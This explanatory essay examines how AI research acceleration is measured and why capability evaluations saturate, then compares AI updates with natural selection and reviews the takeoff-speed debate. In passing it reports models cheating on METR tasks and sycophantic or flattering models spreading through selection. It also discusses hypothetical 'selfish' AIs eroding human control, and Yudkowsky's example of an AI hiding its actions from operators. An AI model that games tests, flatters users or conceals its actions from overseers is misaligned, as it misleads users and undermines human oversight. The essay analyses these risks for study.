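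Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. If the rating model gave higher ratings to August's work than to equivalent work from February, part of the rise would come from the rating.

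Anthropic's safety threshold for AI research depends on something else, a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, which the company has reported as not met. The share of work that Claude leads cannot settle the question. If people spend their time on several kinds of work, their overall speed-up is

speed-up = 1 ÷ Σ (share of work ÷ speed-up of that work)

If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, staff would work 1.35 times as fast. If the 64% or so at AL3 also went 1.5 times as fast, staff would work 1.9 times as fast. Research progress would speed up by less than that, because research also has to wait for computing power.

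Outside estimates of the speed-up differ. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that coding agents alone more than double the output of Anthropic's researchers. He starts from the company's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times. Both figures measure researcher productivity, so neither directly measures how fast AI is progressing.

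Outsiders have examined Anthropic's earlier case more closely than the index. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before research becomes fully automated. A company that watches only for full automation could miss such an acceleration, because its declared level would stay the same. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company with access comparable to that of employees. They could compare the index with the underlying records.

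The threshold also requires acceleration to be sustained, which keeps one unusually good model from triggering it. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, a forecaster argues that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and asks whether the faster pace will last. If progress ran at three times its normal speed for two months and then at normal speed for ten, the average over the year would be only 1.33 times the normal pace. The requirement also means that the company may not recognize a real change of pace until months after it began.

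### When an indicator reaches its ceiling

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The measure is continuous, but METR's existing tasks limit how high it can go. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. A later model could be far better and receive the same description.

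A common way to estimate a horizon h is to fit a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths t:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To estimate the horizon h reliably, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them. The horizon is 64 hours if β is 1 and 32 hours if β is 2, and without longer tasks the evaluator has little basis for choosing between these estimates.

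The estimate is even less stable when there are few long tasks. With ten 16-hour tasks and β equal to 1, completing nine tasks instead of eight raises a model's horizon from 64 hours to 144. A model that completes all ten has no measurable horizon.

METR also gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Near the ceiling, this choice can change the result greatly. In an invented example, a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, completes five honestly, cheats on three and fails two. With β again equal to 1, the horizon is 16 hours if cheating counts as failure, 40 hours if those attempts are left out, and 64 hours if they count as successes. None of these is simply the correct one. Counting cheating as failure gives a better idea of how useful the model is for honest work, but a model that finds a way around a test may be showing the skill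 that worries a security evaluator.

Cyber tests have reached their ceilings as well. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a second version from newer flaws. It has also retired CVE-Bench and the hacking puzzles it had used to assess High, because they no longer distinguished between its models. New tests make progress visible again, but their scores can't be compared with those of older models unless the developer runs the new tests on those models too. Because Critical is the top level of OpenAI's scale, the next model cannot be rated higher, however much more capable it is.

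### When small updates require a new assessment

A level describes a system at the time of its last assessment, so small updates that add up can leave it out of date.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed model, or when six months of further training and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is training computation, adjusted for better methods. Because each model was compared with the last one fully assessed, small updates counted cumulatively, and eight updates that each raised effective compute by 20% would have passed the fourfold limit. The six-month rule covered improvements that the compute measure missed, but a capability that doubled every four months could have grown 2.8-fold before that rule required an assessment.

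The current policy, in force since February 2026, relies instead on periodic Risk Reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the first report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Mythos Preview. Small updates can accumulate between reports. Whether anyone notices their combined effect depends on how closely the next report examines the systems then in use.

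Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to update their report on a model when they have reason to think its safety case no longer holds. They also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Small changes to a model could each be too minor to trigger an update, but the six-month deadline limits how long they can accumulate without one.

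Under the European Commission's guidelines from the same month, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Many small changes could fall below this limit, and so could a single dangerous one, such as removing the model's safeguards, which might take less than 1% of the original computation. Computation is easy to document but only loosely related to how much a model's behavior changes.

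The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one and what effect the changes could have, both separately and together. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes, within the limits the FDA has reviewed, without a new application.

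A plan that sets out changes and performance requirements in advance works best for a product with a defined purpose. The maker of software that detects tumors in scans can specify that it will retrain the software on images from new scanners, and how many tumors each version must find. The developer of a general chatbot cannot list everything people will use it for. Such a plan would probably not have stopped ChatGPT's sycophantic update, because OpenAI was not testing for sycophancy.

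## How deliberate updates differ from natural selection

A manufacturer with an FDA-authorized change plan has to describe its updates before making them. Natural selection has no plan, but it also works by adding small changes to what already exists, and it has produced organisms far more complicated than medical software. Many writers on AI risk therefore use evolution as a guide to how AI systems will change. If the comparison holds, harmful traits could spread among AI systems without any developer choosing them, and the history of life might show how suddenly small changes can produce something new.

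### What selection needs

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others because of those differences. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately creates all three conditions for AI agents competing in a market.

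A deliberate update needs none of them. When Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that shortened its answers, the new version didn't have to outcompete a rival or leave offspring. The two processes differ in several other ways:

| | Natural selection | Deliberate update |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | None. Mutations arise whether or not they would help | The developer aims at an effect and can predict some of the results |
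| Step size | Usually small | Anything from one line of instructions to a new model |
| Speed | Many generations | Hours or days |
| Reversal | Takes a new mutation, or selection in the other direction | A rollback, if the developer has kept the old version |
| Copies that change at once | One | Every copy the developer runs, or any share it chooses |

To see how large the difference in speed is, suppose a genetic variant leaves 1% more offspring than its rivals, so that its advantage s is 0.01. If q is the variant's share of the population, a standard model, used for example in *Carry‐over effects and fitness trade‐offs in marine life histories*, gives the change in that share per generation as

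Δq = sq(1 − q) ÷ (1 + qs)

This multiplies the ratio of the variant to its rivals by 1 + s in each generation. For the variant to go from 1% to 99% of the population, the ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, which is a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so for a small advantage

generations needed ≈ 9.2 ÷ s

A genetic variant with a 1% selective advantage takes about 919 generations to spread through a population, which for humans is about 23,000 years at 25 years per generation. OpenAI rolled out the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in two days.

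Variants spread slowly, so selection acts on each one for many generations. The variant in the example needs about 240 generations to grow from 1% to 10%, and a mutation that reduces its carriers' chances of reproducing rarely becomes that common. Even helpful mutations usually disappear. Chance eliminates about 98% of new mutations with a 1% advantage while they exist in only a few copies.

Unlike a trait under natural selection, an update spreads because somebody approved it, so a harmful one can reach every user before anyone notices the harm. A staged rollout restores part of the trial that selection provides by exposing only some users at first, and a rollback can undo in a day a change that selection might take hundreds of generations to remove. But a rollback does not repair past harm or reach downloaded copies of open-weight models. Some traits also pass into later models through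 training, as happened with GPT-5.5's tendency to mention goblins.

### Why large random changes rarely help

In 1930, the biologist Ronald Fisher published a geometric model that explains why evolution tends to take small steps. The review *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* describes the model as a landscape with a single peak, where each axis is a trait and the peak is the best combination of traits. With only two traits, the landscape is like a map, and *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach* draws a circle around the peak through the organism's position. Every point on the circle is equally fit. A mutation moves the organism in a random direction and helps only if the organism lands inside the circle.

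*Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* notes that Fisher's question was how often a mutation of a given size r helps an organism at distance z from the peak. If the mutation points at an angle θ to the direction of the peak, the new distance is given by

(new distance)² = z² + r² − 2zr cos θ

The mutation helps if the new distance is less than z, which requires cos θ to be greater than r/2z. With n traits, the cosine for a random direction follows roughly a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. The chance that the mutation helps is therefore about

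P = 1 − Φ(r√n ÷ 2z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For an organism with 100 traits, the formula gives these values:

| Size of the change, relative to the distance from the peak | Chance that a random change helps |
|---|---|
| 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 40% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 0.13% |

Tiny random mutations help almost half the time, but only slightly. Large ones almost always do harm, because when many traits are involved, far more changes lead sideways than toward the fitness peak.

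A developer who knows even roughly which direction to go avoids this limit. A change that points 60 degrees away from the ideal direction still helps, provided it is shorter than the distance to the peak. A random change as long as that distance would help about once in 3.5 million tries. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, supplies such a direction by calculating how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares gradient descent to natural selection because it strengthens useful patterns of weights and weakens others, but calls it a highly directed form of selection.

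Developers aim an update using a measure of error, so the update can move a system toward its target on the traits they measure and away from the best value on traits nobody checks. In the review's version of Fisher's model, the loss of fitness depends on the square of the distance from the peak. Suppose a chatbot starts with the right balance between warmth and candor, and each of ten updates shifts it one unit toward warmth. The first shift lowers fitness by about one unit and the tenth lowers it by 19, because the total loss rises from 81 to 100. A developer who measured only the size of each shift would not see that the losses were growing.

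Fisher's model also assumes that there is one best combination of traits and that a given mutation always shifts the traits in the same way. The first assumption doesn't hold for a general chatbot, because a programmer and a lonely teenager need different things from it. The second often fails in biology, and it fails in software whenever one update changes the effect of another.

### Where selection does act on AI

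Selection occurs in AI development whenever people choose among variants by their results. A developer that deliberately rewards a model for high user ratings does not choose all the traits that lead to those ratings. For example, answers that flatter users can become more common without anyone intending it.

A/B tests work similarly. If a developer makes 20 variants of an update and releases the one that users rate most highly, the winner's rating will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. If ratings and flattery have a correlation of 0.3, the winner will also be about 0.56 standard deviations more flattering than the average variant. A single test of two variants selects only weakly, with an expected shift of 0.17 standard deviations. But if the developer built 20 new variants from each winner and they varied as much as the first batch, five rounds would add 2.8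 standard deviations of flattery.

At the scale of whole models, *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, a 2026 study, matches common practices in AI development with Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Models inherit traits when developers fine-tune an existing model or reuse its training data. Changes to the data and training goals create variation. Models with high benchmark scores attract funding and users, so they have more successors. The study calls this reproduction "semi-directed" because developers shape each new model while the market influences which models they build on.

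Researchers help select which AI model designs survive. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) treats their intuitions, their choice of benchmarks and peer review as the environment in which this selection happens. It also warns of a loop in which researchers who rely on AI tools come to favor designs those tools can easily evaluate.

Selection cannot remove a fault that every available model shares. The same paper cites a companion study of 568 forecasting questions, in which the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.77. The paper presents this as evidence that supposedly independent systems fail in the same ways. But part of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong. Showing that the models share particular weaknesses would require comparing them with human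 forecasters on the same questions.

Users also imitate one another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who tend to copy the AI assistants of more successful peers. The users can tell each other which model they use, what general attitude they have asked it to adopt and how satisfied they are, but not the assistant's exact strategy, because people often don't know it. This kind of copying could favor an assistant that gets good results for its user while harming other people, since the user sees the results but may never see the harm. The researchers study where imitation eventually leads but don't predict how long it would take.

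One AI model could displace another quickly by biological standards. If the ratio of a new model's users to its rival's doubled every month, the new model would go from 1% to 99% of the market in just over 13 months. An update to either model could spread much faster, reaching all its users in a day or two.

### Separating selection from updates

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates the effect of selection from changes within each variant. It can be applied to AI models that compete for users. Let rₖ be the incident rate of model k, and let wₖ be the model's new share of traffic divided by its old share. The change in the average incident rate R is then

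ΔR = Cov(w, r) + E(wΔr)

Both terms weight the models by their old shares of traffic. The covariance measures selection and is positive if riskier models gain traffic. The other term is the average effect of updates, which counts more for models whose share of traffic has grown.

In this invented example, users move from a safer model to a riskier one while both developers improve their products:

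| | Share before | Share after | Incidents per 1,000 uses before | Incidents per 1,000 uses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 30% | 50% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 1.6 | 1.8 |

With the new shares and the old rates, the average would have been 2.0, so selection adds 0.4. The updates subtract 0.2, but they would have had to lower both rates by more than 0.4 to reduce the average.

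Selection in this sense is a mix effect between models, and the equation does not explain why users moved. If they chose B because it was cheaper, its higher incident rate was only a side effect of that choice. If they chose it because it refuses fewer requests, the same trait may both attract users and cause the incidents. A's developer would then have a reason to loosen its own safeguards, and its next update might raise the incident rate. Market shares and incident rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a survey of people who switched could.

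### Would selection favor selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known warning about evolution among AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates it. He argues that competition pushes companies to hand more and more work to AI, which leads to a large population of competing systems. These systems meet the conditions for natural selection, which often favors selfish traits. Over time, the systems that spread most would be those that increase their own influence at people's expense, and people would find it hard to regain control.

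"Selfish" here describes an effect and does not require a motive. One of the paper's examples is an AI that helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand. The AI counts as selfish because it reduces human control, even if everyone involved only wanted a better product.

The simplest objection to comparing AI updates with natural selection is that people control how AI systems reproduce. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), this will be true at least at first, because people decide which systems receive computing power. Breeders have similar control over dogs and have made them much tamer than wolves. But their control has limits, and when they selected bulldogs for flat faces, they also got dogs that have trouble breathing.

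Another objection to Hendrycks's argument is that developers can change traits directly. A breeder can only select from existing variation, but a developer that discovers a dangerous tendency can try to train it out of the next version of every copy. In terms of the Price equation, the argument holds only if selection for harmful traits outweighs the updates that remove them. That depends on whether developers can detect those traits and whether removing them drives customers away. Selection for a harmful trait should be weak if users notice and dislike it, as they would if a system deleted their files, and stronger if the trait pleases users while harming someone else.

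There is little evidence for either side so far. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* notes that most warnings about AI evolution are abstract, and that researchers still disagree about how far evolutionary processes will occur in AI systems. The experimenters built the conditions for selection into their simulation, so it can show what happens when those conditions hold, but not how strongly they hold in the real market.

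The balance could change as AI systems design more of their successors. Traits would then depend partly on how well earlier systems designed and spread their descendants, according to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. The paper also cites Fisher's theorem that selection without mutation always raises a population's average fitness. Fitness here means success at being copied, so a population of AI systems could become steadily fitter while becoming less useful to people.

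If human control ends and the new conditions no longer favor well-aligned systems, the effects might still take a long time to appear. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) simulates six types of AI over 200 AI generations. The mix of types does not change at once after such a shift, so measurements taken soon afterward could be falsely reassuring. The length of the delay depends on what counts as a generation. A type with a 5% advantage needs about 184 generations to go from 1% to 99%. That takes about 61 years if a generation is a new model every four months, but six months if it is a daily copy made by a self-copying agent.

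### Bacteria that began to eat citrate

Selection can also produce an abrupt change after a long period when nothing seems to happen. Since the late 1980s, the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues have kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving in flasks. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports a total of more than 68,000 generations. The flasks contain a little sugar and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present.

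*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that some cells in one population began to eat the citrate after 15 years, and their descendants came to dominate that population. None of the other eleven populations had acquired the ability after 30 years. A chart of citrate use in the successful population would have stayed at zero for 15 years and then risen sharply.

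When Lenski's team restarted evolution from frozen samples, bacteria from later generations were more likely than those from early ones to evolve the ability to use citrate again, apparently because they already carried mutations that helped. *Evolution retraces its steps to advance* (Kliebenstein, 2015) describes two mutations with opposite effects on citrate synthase, an enzyme in the cell's basic metabolism. One helped make citrate use possible, and the other later refined it by partly undoing the first change.

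Biologists call this historical contingency. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* uses the term for mutations whose benefit depends heavily on which other mutations came before. Fisher's model allows a simple form of it, in which a mutation always shifts the traits in the same way, but whether the shift helps depends on where earlier mutations have left the organism. For example, a mutation that corrects an overshoot is useful only after the overshoot. Leon and colleagues conclude that the lineage also had to keep its potential to adapt until competition had subsided, so the preparatory mutations alone may not explain the long wait.

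Researchers dispute how much the wait reveals about evolution in general. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question whether the single success in Lenski's flasks shows that citrate use depends on a rare sequence of events. Their laboratory had produced citrate-eating *E. coli* much faster by selecting for the trait directly. Lenski's bacteria competed mainly for sugar, so selection barely favored partial progress toward citrate use. The same trait can therefore appear quickly under direct selection, or suddenly and late without it.

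Software can also have hidden preparatory changes. In the systems that run Claude, for example, a workaround concealed a deeper fault until engineers removed the workaround. Testing updates one at a time would miss an effect that appears only when two are combined. Twenty updates can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many to test separately. A developer can instead test the complete system before release, but that works only if the tests cover the behavior that the combination affects.

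### Human evolution as a precedent

Our own species is the most disputed evolutionary precedent for sudden AI progress. Human and chimpanzee brains are biologically similar, but only humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. Some AI researchers infer that a modest improvement in an AI's design could bring a sudden, huge gain in general ability. They often call this a "sharp left turn" when they also expect the system's safety training to stop working at the same time.

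Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans is a misleading precedent for AI progress. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so it left easy improvements in that ability unused. Progress was rapid once selection began to favor them. AI developers are already trying to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements along the way, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

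A smooth takeoff can still be fast by ordinary standards. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, many times the usual rate. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even this gradual scenario is much faster than any mainstream forecast. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

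Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the opposite view, replied in 2021 that smooth technical progress need not have smooth effects. For example, an AI has good reason to behave if it can hide 95% of its actions from its operators, but not if it can hide all of them. He also thinks human evolution is evidence about intelligence itself, because a fairly small number of genetic changes gave humans abilities in many areas at once. In his view, designs with this property must therefore exist, and AI researchers might come across one whatever they are optimizing for.

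*Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* argues against the idea that one mutation gave humans language. It draws on geneticist Allen Orr's result that the benefits of beneficial mutations follow an exponential distribution, so only about one beneficial mutation in 22,000 has more than ten times the average benefit. Human language therefore more likely came from many small steps than from a single decisive change. This does not rule out Yudkowsky's view, because several small steps could still reach a threshold.

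Christiano's argument applies to whatever developers are optimizing, and he acknowledges that other traits can change very quickly. Developers work hard to raise usefulness and measure it constantly, so it may well rise smoothly. But few of them optimize how often a chatbot encourages a delusion, and many don't measure it. By Christiano's reasoning, a steadily rising capability index would be poor evidence that such harms will also change steadily.

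### Culture as the missing ingredient

Quintin Pope offers a different explanation of humanity's leap in capabilities in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Humans also pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

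The figure is very rough, because it treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of genetic change, but the main point doesn't depend on the exact number. Human achievements could take off without a sudden improvement in brains once people stopped losing most of what they learned.

Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development that someone could suddenly eliminate. Developers put most of their computing power into training large models directly, whereas evolution ran billions of steps of learning, deleted the result and then slightly adjusted the starting point. He concludes that human evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn in AI. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, an example from which other carmakers can learn almost nothing.

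Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from precedent, because historical cases nearly always work somewhat differently from the case at hand. Pope replied in the comments that the car example was meant to show two situations that look alike but have entirely different causes. They disagree partly about how sure one can be of the cause. Pope is right that the precedent adds little if culture fully explains the human leap, but the leap should still count as some evidence if culture is only the most plausible of several explanations.

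Others accept Pope's account of the past but expect AI to go through a similar change. In the discussion of Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Steven Byrnes points out that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. The language models of 2023 could not keep improving their own weights in this way. Byrnes argues that if someone made such autonomous learning work reliably, progress could be very fast, as it was for AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games within days by playing against itself.

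This depends not only on passing on knowledge but also on judging which new ideas are sound and building on them. A computer can check a chess move or a formal proof, but no automatic check exists for a business plan or a theory of history. Pope replied that a system can teach itself in any field where it is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. Another participant saw no reason to expect progress in autonomous learning to be more abrupt than in other techniques, and a third noted that experiments take time. An AI that designs an experiment in an hour may still have to wait three weeks for the result.

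Reasoning models provide a partial test, because developers train them heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. They brought a jump above the previous trend in most of Epoch AI's measures, most clearly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The jump did not come close to AlphaZero's rise within days.

Pope himself thinks a fast takeoff is possible in two other ways: AI systems could gather new data that improve their own abilities, or they could contribute to AI research. He expects that their research contributions could make progress much faster around the time they exceed those of people. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, so by that measure AI had not yet reached that point.
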